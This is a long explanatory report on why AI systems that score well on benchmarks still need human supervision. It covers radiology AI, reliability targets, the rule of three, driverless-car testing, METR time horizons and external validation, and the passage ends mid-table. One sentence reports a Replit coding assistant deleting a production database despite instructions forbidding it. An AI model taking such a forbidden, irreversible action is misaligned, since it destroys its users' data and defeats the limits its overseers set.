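# Human oversight and brittleness as barriers to deploying learned systems

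## Why a benchmark score does not make a working system

Learned systems, which get their behaviour from training on data instead of from hand-written rules, now drive cars, read medical scans, write code and process office paperwork. Many of them matched or beat people on a standard test years before anyone let them do the job unattended, and many still work only with a person supervising them. They need supervision because they fail in conditions that the test did not contain, and the cost of supervising them takes up a good part of what they were supposed to save. Anyone deciding whether to deploy such a system needs to know how much human attention it will require, and for how long, as well as how it scored.

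### Ten years of radiology

Radiologists interpret X-rays and other medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was present, remembers no objections from the other researchers on stage. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that software would take over the diagnostic task, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice about training doctors, which was mostly outside it.

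A year later the prediction seemed to be coming true. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on 98,637 chest X-rays from a public collection and tested its ability to detect pneumonia on 420 more from the same collection. Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, labelled the same 420. Both were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that are right) and recall (the share of pneumonia cases the reader finds). The network got 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

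That result is narrower than its reputation suggests. One of the four radiologists had an F1 score of 0.442, above the network's, and the confidence interval for the difference between the network and the radiologists' average ran from 0.005 to 0.084, only just excluding zero. No later diagnosis was used to check who was right. Each reader was scored against the labels of the other readers, so F1 here measures agreement, and the radiologists evidently agreed rather little. The radiologists' task also differed somewhat from their usual work, because they had only a single frontal view and no patient history, although the paper notes that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view.

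Hospitals meanwhile kept hiring radiologists. American residency programmes, where new doctors train in a specialty, offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The 2026 places in a table from the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026) add up to 1,239. With interventional radiology (image-guided procedures), the total is 1,478, up 5% in a year, though Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) also reports fewer applicants. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a recruiter's count of 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026 and average pay of $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before.

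Staffing figures are weak evidence about the software, however. An ageing population and wider insurance cover raised the demand for scans, and the number of training places limits how many new radiologists can qualify, so pay could stay high even if each scan took less of a doctor's time. Gans reads the profession's survival as a good sign for other jobs. But Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and most jobs have no such rule protecting them.

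Hinton now calls his prediction that AI would replace radiologists a bad one. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), an interview from June, he says that cheaper reading led to more scans, and that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who only interpreted images. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulting on a few tricky ones. On the second reason, Works in Progress cites a 2012 study in three hospitals, where radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader fairly objected that the total included meals, teaching and interventional procedures, so the share is probably much higher for the kind of radiologist people imagine replacing.

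Models that beat radiologists on a benchmark have trouble repeating that performance in a hospital. Works in Progress lists this reason first, and it matters most to a buyer, but it is not one of the two reasons Hinton gives.

### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. CheXNet, for example, was tested on 420 X-rays and scored by F1. That score carries over to a new hospital only to the extent that the hospital's scans resemble those X-rays.

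Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. Another hospital may have different scanners, patients or recording practices (Works in Progress mentions accuracy losses of up to 20 percentage points). Some shifts do no harm, but a system is brittle if its performance drops sharply after a change in conditions that a competent person would hardly notice. Radiologists recognise surgical staples at a glance, but one told Works in Progress about a model that labels them as haemorrhages because metal leaves bright streaks on the image.

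These problems also occur outside medicine. *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, by Chowdhury and Kumar, describes Devin, an early coding agent that scored impressively on a software benchmark. In hands-on trials, it failed unexpectedly with some tools and got stuck in error-prone loops on complex problems. Chowdhury and Kumar call this unreliable performance, as distinct from poor performance. Both run organisations that evaluate AI systems, and newer agents have since overtaken Devin, so their account illustrates the pattern but does not measure how common it is now. The distinction is still useful because the same average score can come from failures scattered at random or from failures concentrated in one kind of case, and those two systems need very different handling.

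An operating domain is the stated conditions under which a system may work, such as places, weather, patients or types of task. IDx-DR, software that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage, has an unusually explicit one. The patient must be an adult who has not already been diagnosed with such damage, and the clinic must supply two correctly centred photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils the photographs, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

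Supervision is the human work of watching, checking, correcting or advising a system in use. It comes in four forms, which differ mainly in what determines the hours of work required.

| Form of supervision | What the person does | Example | Hours grow with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every output | Reviews each output before it takes effect | A radiologist reads the scan and signs the report | Number of cases |
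| Watching and taking over | Follows the system as it works, ready to take control | A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test car | Hours of operation |
| Answering requests | Waits for a signal that the system needs help, then advises or decides | An eye specialist sees the patients whom IDx-DR refers | Number of requests |
| Auditing a sample | Reviews some outputs after they have taken effect | A manager rereads 50 of last week's automated replies to customers | Size of the sample |

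Full checking and continuous watching in principle cover every case, but they take about as much work when nothing goes wrong as when something does. Answering requests can take far less, but a person never sees a mistake that triggers no request. An audit comes too late for the cases it covers, but it can be used to estimate the error rate and detect when it is rising.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

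The same model can assist a person, who makes the decision after seeing its output, or act alone, in which case its output is final and no one reviews it before it affects a patient, customer or road user.

Nearly all medical imaging AI assists physicians rather than working autonomously. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in February 2026 radiology accounted for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that physicians still made the diagnoses. IDx-DR is one of a handful of devices cleared to work without a physician reading the image.

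Systems that assist people spread sooner than systems that act alone, mainly because a buyer can start using them without knowing how they will fail. A hospital already employs radiologists, who see the output before it can hurt anyone. An assisting system can also be useful even if it does very little of the job. Most radiology models perform one task on one type of image, such as detecting lung nodules on a chest CT (a scan that builds up cross-sections of the body). Such a model can provide a decent second opinion, but it can't replace a radiologist, who has to notice whatever is there. A system that acts alone must handle every case it receives or reliably recognise the ones it can't, so regulators and insurers require much more of it.

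Tools that assist radiologists are easier to start using, but each shift still needs a radiologist. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarises a vendor's finding that the shortage of radiologists leads hospitals to buy AI to add capacity, not to replace readers. Rad AI sells software that drafts the conclusions section of reports, which Quiroz-Gutierrez says is meant to save radiologists close to an hour per shift. That saving is useful if the figure holds. Even assisting tools, however, have spread less than the count of authorised devices suggests. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying it in radiology reported a high degree of success.

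### Fifty errors and a thousand checks

A system that handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 95% of them right makes 50 errors a day. Nobody knows which 50 cases are wrong, so a person who has to catch the errors must check all 1,000. If someone could identify the errors, a person would redo only those 50 cases, and the system would have removed 95% of the work.

Now suppose the developer raises accuracy to 99%. Errors fall from 50 a day to 10, a big improvement on a benchmark, but the checker still has to review all 1,000 cases. The checker used to find one error in every 20 cases and now finds one in every 100, which if anything makes it harder to stay attentive. Knowable Magazine describes radiologists as having to evaluate every AI decision, the vast majority of them correct, to find the rare one that is wrong.

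The labour a system saves depends on how long checking its output takes compared with doing the case from scratch. If a check takes half as long, the system saves at most half the labour, and less if anyone has to make corrections. If it takes just as long, the system saves nothing. Radiology is close to the second case, since confirming that a scan is clean means looking at the scan. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who co-wrote the CheXNet paper, says that detection software can even slow radiologists down, because they have to find each detection and decide whether it is real. Yee (2026), in *Week in Review*, mentions a study of lung scans in which AI helped to flag more nodules but did not shorten the time radiologists took.

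A person who scores lower than a system may still catch some of its misses. In a hypothetical case that Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine, a tool finds 95% of lung nodules and a radiologist finds 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the tool would miss 50 and the radiologist 100. If their misses were unrelated, only 5 nodules would escape both. Real misses overlap because a faint nodule is hard for anyone to see, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 5 and 50. That range also assumes that the radiologist never dismisses a correct detection. Still, the hospital is choosing between the tool alone and the tool with a radiologist, and comparing the tool's score with the radiologist's does not settle that choice.

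A system that scores well on a benchmark can still fail in conditions the benchmark didn't include. While such undiscovered failures may exist, someone has to check every output, and the supervision uses up the savings that would justify deployment. To stop checking, a firm needs evidence that the remaining errors are rare enough to accept, which takes far more cases than a typical benchmark contains. For example, 420 X-rays are too few to establish an error rate of one in a thousand.

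### How far firms have moved

The most recent large survey on the question is *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy McKinsey. It defines AI agents as systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling meant that the organisation had gone past experiments and pilots in at least one business function. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

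The numbers are much lower within any single function. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents to the same survey report scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Large firms have moved past the trial stage somewhere, but few have done so in any particular kind of work.

Financial returns have not kept pace. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025, although 80% said that AI made them personally more productive. This pattern would appear if supervision used up the savings, if companies were slow to reorganise, which is closer to McKinsey's own explanation, or if the models were expensive to run. About a fifth of respondents said that running costs had constrained use. The survey results cannot distinguish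 between these explanations.

The McKinsey survey's 1,719 respondents, from 97 countries, answered online between May and June 2026 and described their own organisations, with no outside check on what they counted as scaling. Of those who answered the questions about their own use of AI, 44% held C-level posts and only 13% were individual contributors, so the people most likely to check AI output are the smallest group in the sample. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. The 13-point rise among large firms is probably real, since it is large for a group of 595 respondents, but the level is less reliable. Respondents' forecasts are less reliable still. In the 2025 sample, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but 14% of the 2026 sample reported that it had. McKinsey gives no figure for the hours that staff spend supervising agents, so a firm that counts as scaling may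 still have someone reading every output.

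## Setting the reliability the job needs and the testing that would show it

The more harm a system's errors do, the rarer they must be before a firm can stop checking for them. An accuracy score doesn't measure that harm, because it gives a misspelt name the same weight as an emptied bank account.

### Turning a job into a target

A system's expected loss is the rate of each type of failure multiplied by its severity, summed over all types. The obvious limit to set on that loss is the amount caused by the people who do the work now.

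Take a company that pays 1,000 refunds a day and is considering an AI agent for the job, with these made-up numbers:

| Failure | Cost of one | Staff, per 1,000 refunds | Agent, per 1,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt letter | $2 | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong amount paid | $200 | 5 | 2 |
| Bank details sent to a stranger | $20,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss | | $1,240 | $2,410 |

The agent makes about 7 errors for every 25 the staff make, so it would score much better on a benchmark that counts errors. But it would cost the company almost twice as much, because it leaks bank details ten times as often. If its other error rates stay the same, the agent matches the staff on cost only if it leaks details in no more than one refund in 24,000, so the company has to test for that rate.

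The company could also accept a higher loss in exchange for the wages it saves, as long as it bears the loss itself. That trade is harder to defend when the harm falls on a patient or a pedestrian, who gets none of the savings.

Staff error rates are usually hard to establish because few firms record them carefully. Someone therefore has to recheck a sample of finished human work by the rules that will apply to the system. Otherwise, the firm compares the system with an imaginary flawless employee, and may reject a system that would have reduced its losses.

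An average can also hide a rare catastrophe. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's safety by the same product, the probability that it breaks a rule times the severity of the harm. The paper leaves that score out of its overall reliability average and treats safety as a separate hard limit, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

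Older engineering fields do the same. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For SIL 4, the strictest level in a common standard for industrial safety systems, they give a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. That figure is second-hand, and the standard treats equipment that acts on demand differently from equipment that runs continuously, so a buyer should look up the limit for their case. Few learned systems need to be this reliable. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no one can confirm the aviation target by flying and waiting. Engineers have to argue from the design that a system meets it, by working out how each part can fail and what happens next, which is much harder with a neural network.

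### Long jobs multiply small failures

Many jobs are chains of steps. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the job, the whole job succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step needs to be about 99.99% reliable.

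Real steps are seldom independent. Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of its steps, but all the failures come from the 1% of accounts held in a foreign currency. Each refund concerns one account, so 99 refunds in 100 go through without a failure, even though the average step is no more reliable than before. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, shows some of this clustering. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker kept by METR, a Berkeley organisation that tests AI agents.

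Agents can also repair their own errors. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step notices and fixes nine errors in ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. The newer models still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback.

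An agent can repair an error only if it can notice and undo it. A coding agent that breaks a test can try again and rerun the test. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, which no later step can undo without a backup. Because errors cluster and some get repaired, multiplying per-step success rates gives a poor estimate of success on a whole job. A buyer should measure success on whole jobs and use the multiplication only as a warning that high per-step scores can still leave whole jobs unreliable.

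### How many clean trials a target takes

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate *p* and gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With any higher failure rate, a run with no failures would be less than 5% likely. This is what statisticians call the rule of three, that no failures in *n* trials puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

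A perfect score on the 420 X-rays used for CheXNet would therefore show only that the error rate is below about 0.7%. The refund company needs a leak rate of at most one in 24,000, so someone has to check 72,000 refunds, or 72 days' worth, and find no leaks. If one leak turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* and the company needs some 114,000 refunds instead.

A system that only just meets its target will nearly always fail this test. At a true rate of one leak in 24,000, the company should expect three leaks in 72,000 refunds, and the chance of seeing none is 5%. A system that leaks a tenth as often as the target allows still fails about one time in four. So the company needs either a system much more reliable than the target or a longer test that allows a few leaks.

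The rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of future cases and that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, a software update or a new group of customers restarts the count. Vendors of learned systems often replace their models every few months, so the results of a 72-day test may not apply for long.

### Self-driving cars and 275 million miles

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the report used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles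 an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years. Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles as of 2016.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before the public started using them. They calculated how many miles of test driving this would take, looking at injuries as well as deaths, and some of the results were in the hundreds of billions.

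One response is to count less severe events. American drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet could show with 95% confidence that its injury rate is no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury. This shorter test is a guide to the fleet's death rate only if injuries and deaths rise and fall together, as they roughly do for human drivers. A learned system might avoid nearly all minor collisions but, on rare occasions, drive at full speed into a stationary lorry it failed to detect.

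Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing road tests with simulators, accelerated testing, mathematical models, staged scenarios and pilot studies. A simulator can repeat the same dangerous junction a million times overnight. But it contains only the hazards that someone recorded or thought to include, and the failures that matter most to a buyer are often ones nobody thought of. Simulated miles can replace road miles only to the extent that the simulator's past predictions have matched what happened on real roads.

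Analysts can also compare crashes by type, such as driverless cars' collisions with pedestrians and those of human drivers on the same streets. This is fairer than using the national death rate, which includes motorways, old cars and drunk drivers. It can also show that a system with a good overall record is worse than people at avoiding one type of crash. Dividing an already small number of crashes by type leaves even fewer in each group, but the crash records of driverless fleets now make some of these comparisons possible.

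None of these replies shows an error in the arithmetic. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, defended the report in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He argued that the conclusion holds for anyone whose only evidence is how far the car has driven without an accident. Other evidence can shorten the wait, but it requires an assumption that somebody has to defend. Waiting also has a downside. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that early release could let the cars improve sooner and save more lives overall, but also that public anger at early crashes could stop the industry.

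### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Miles are a suitable unit for measuring reliability in driving, but office and software jobs vary in length from minutes to weeks. METR therefore measures an agent by its time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which it succeeds with a given probability. The agent is usually several times faster than the expert. METR runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time, and finds where it crosses 50% or 80%.

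The 50% horizon gets the most attention because it is the easiest to estimate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all, and for a buyer he is right. A buyer needs to know how much shorter the tasks have to be before an agent rarely fails.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, in the way that a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, *T*, and the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*T*. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for the length at which success equals *p* gives:

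*t* = *T* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, the longest task it can complete with 80% reliability is 0.32 times the length of task it completes half the time. For 99% reliability the fraction is 1/69, so an agent that succeeds on half of five-hour tasks could be trusted at 99% only on tasks of about four minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that measured 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts they would be about three times shorter. The table shows both horizons for three models. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) repeats METR's original figures for GPT-5. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, Marcus discusses the 50% figure, and the 80% figure comes from *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR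 horizon* on Blockchain.News, a trade site.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 hours | Over 3 hours | Roughly 0.19 | About 5 hours |

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, seems to fall further below the prediction. METR (2026) put its 50% horizon at 320 minutes, which would mean an 80% horizon of 103 minutes if the failure rate were constant. Ord later described its performance at 80% as only average. If that means an 80% horizon close to GPT-5's 25 minutes, it is less than a tenth of the 50% horizon.

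No single pair is strong evidence on its own. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable, so the Mythos ratio could easily be wrong. Still, the ratios miss the prediction in the same direction, which is the worse one for a buyer.

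### What nobody has measured at 99%

Ord has since withdrawn the constant failure rate because of evidence from Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying machine failure and patient survival. The curve has an extra parameter, *k*, that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. A *k* of 1 means a constant rate, and a *k* below 1 means a falling one. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, and 0.37 for humans. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) gives a typical value of about 0.6 for the models.

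If the failure rate falls during a task, the agent is more reliable on tasks longer than its 50% horizon than a constant rate would predict, but less reliable on shorter ones, because more of the failures come early. With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the measured pairs than the constant-rate figure of 0.32. The 99% horizon drops from 1/69 of the 50% horizon to about 1/1,160, so the agent with a five-hour half-life is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 16 seconds.

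METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times longer. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly skew the result. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99% success at a single task length takes 300 trials without a failure, and METR's collection has 228 tasks of all lengths. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very low failure rates might take 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

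The curves may not describe what happens within a task. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent fails at a constant rate on each kind, most successes on long tasks will come from the easy kind. The combined curve will then look as though the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve cannot distinguish this mix of tasks from a real fall in the failure rate within tasks. Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to try to separate the two, and found no evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise, as it would if mistakes piled up, though that result depends on assumptions the data can't confirm.

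OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work also suggest that the kind of task matters a great deal. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), its agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8. If the agents failed at a constant rate per hour of task length, they would complete about 21% of the longer tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. Researchers choose what to hand over, so the longer tasks may be ones that suited the agents. By type of work, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

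These rates are also far below what METR's horizons suggest for tasks of the same length. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data, that the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A published horizon can help a buyer choose which agents to try, but the 80% or 99% figure for a particular job has to come from trials on that job.

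### The price of each further nine

Engineers count reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each further nine means a tenth as many failures. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI team, has claimed that each one also takes about the same amount of work. If so, a system that took a year to go from a demonstration to 90% would need about three more years at the same pace to reach 99.99%.

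Time horizons give the claim some support. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 207 and 204 days. If horizons at higher success rates grow at that pace too, each additional nine takes the same amount of time. With a constant failure rate, adding a nine cuts the horizon tenfold, and recovering that length takes about two years at one doubling every seven months. At the faster pace that METR measured from 2024, one doubling every 89 days, it takes about ten months, or sixteen with *k* at 0.6. But these estimates assume that a pattern researchers have checked only up to 80% continues to 99% and beyond. They also measure time rather than effort, and the industry's spending rose steeply over the same years.

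The claim looks far too optimistic when measured in computing power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord describes scaling in which halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computation. A full nine is a little over three halvings, so it would multiply the computation by about 10²⁰, which is not feasible. But Ord's example concerns brute scaling, and engineers can also fix a particular fault or have the system refuse a troublesome kind of case.

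How much those methods improve reliability depends on where the failures come from. If one fault causes nine failures in ten, fixing it adds a full nine of reliability. If the failures come from thousands of rare situations, each repair removes very few of them, and the next nine may need ten times as many repairs as the last. Driving is probably like this, but a clerical job with a few standard forms may not be. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Their score combines several properties and doesn't count nines, but their finding is a reason to doubt that each new model will automatically add nines.

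A buyer who has seen a system improve from 90% to 99% reliability can reasonably assume, for planning, that reaching 99.9% will take about as much work again, though this may well be too hopeful. The amount of testing grows with each step. By the rule of three, the buyer needs about 30 trials without a failure to show 90% reliability, 300 to show 99% and 3,000 to show 99.9%, and a person has to check the result of each one.

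## Finding how the system fails outside its test set

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of future cases. Benchmarks seldom meet this assumption, because developers usually take the test cases from the same collection as the training data, as they did for CheXNet. To find out how a system fails elsewhere, a buyer has to deliberately test it under different conditions. It helps to know first why learned systems are brittle.

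### Why a good score may not carry over

One cause is shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions, such as real use. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but failed when the shapes swapped corners, because it had learned position instead of shape. A test set drawn at random from the same collection can't expose this, because its stars and moons are in the same corners as in the training images.

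Training can also produce many different models with the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies did almost equally well on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on pixelated or otherwise degraded images. The team found the same problem in networks that screen eye photographs, which performed similarly on photographs from familiar cameras but differently on those from a camera type missing from the training data. A vendor that retrains its system may therefore replace a robust version with a brittle one without any change in the benchmark score, so a buyer should repeat the tests in this section after every update.

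An average can also hide a group of cases on which the system does badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, but 0.77 for the untreated patients, who are the ones a hospital wants the software to find.

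Finally, a benchmark may measure something other than what the system's users need. Automated tests can confirm that a code change fixes a bug, but not that the resulting code will be maintainable. An alarm for a dangerous infection may count as correct even if it goes off after the doctor has started treatment.

### Trying the system at other sites

External validation means running the system on cases from places that supplied none of its training data. A buyer should include cases from its own site, establish the right answers independently, and compare the system's performance with the figure the developer reported. The test can use stored records, or the system can run silently alongside the staff, so nobody has to act on its output.

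In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that detect pneumonia work as well at hospitals they were not trained on. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, networks did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals than on new images from the hospitals they were trained on. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

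Zech and colleagues also found a likely reason. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, and a network could identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gave an AUC of 0.861 without examining the lungs. Developers now commonly train on images from many hospitals, which makes the quirks of any one of them less useful. But pooling also created this shortcut, because pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in the other's.

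The best-known failure in a product already on sale is that of an early-warning model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, had sold the model to hundreds of hospitals and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 stays with sepsis.

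Staff would have had to check about eight patients for each true case. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time to only 183 of the 843, so the hospital would have handled about 38 alerts for each patient who stood to benefit. Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts but not the AUC.

Epic has since replaced that version. According to Ross (2022), in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data. It also adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis starts and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by picking up on that suspicion. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation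 of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the original model performed close to chance when they counted only the predictions it made before doctors ordered a blood culture.

External validation measures how much performance the system loses, but usually doesn't show why. Zech and colleagues had to run a separate experiment to find the cause. External validation also covers only the sites tested, as they were at the time, so a hospital that later buys a new scanner is effectively an untested site.

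### Splitting the results by group and condition

The buyer can learn more from the same test cases by breaking the score down by type of patient or customer, equipment, language, time of day and anything else that might matter. This takes little extra work and can turn a vague worry about brittleness into a specific limit on the operating domain. For example, if a system fails mainly on photographs from one camera, the clinic can exclude that camera.

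Small groups are the main difficulty. Splitting 420 X-rays evenly into ten groups leaves 42 in each, and by the rule of three, even a perfect result on 42 only shows that the error rate is below about 7%. Splitting also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, on average one group will look unusually bad by chance. A buyer should list the groups of most concern before seeing any results, collect extra cases for them, and treat any other bad group as a reason to collect more data.

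A breakdown also reveals only the groups that somebody has labelled. The public X-ray collection did not record which patients had chest drains, so Oakden-Rayner had to look at the images and label them. Reading a few dozen failures and asking what they have in common is slower than sorting a spreadsheet, but it can reveal a group nobody had thought of.

### Four properties of a reliable agent

Agents need further tests because they take many steps, use other software and may respond differently to the same request. Rabanser and colleagues provide the most complete set so far. They surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries judge reliability, then chose four dimensions of it with twelve measures in total. Each measure is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

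| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, follow similar steps and use similar resources | For results, the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds when tools fail, data formats change or users reword a request | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
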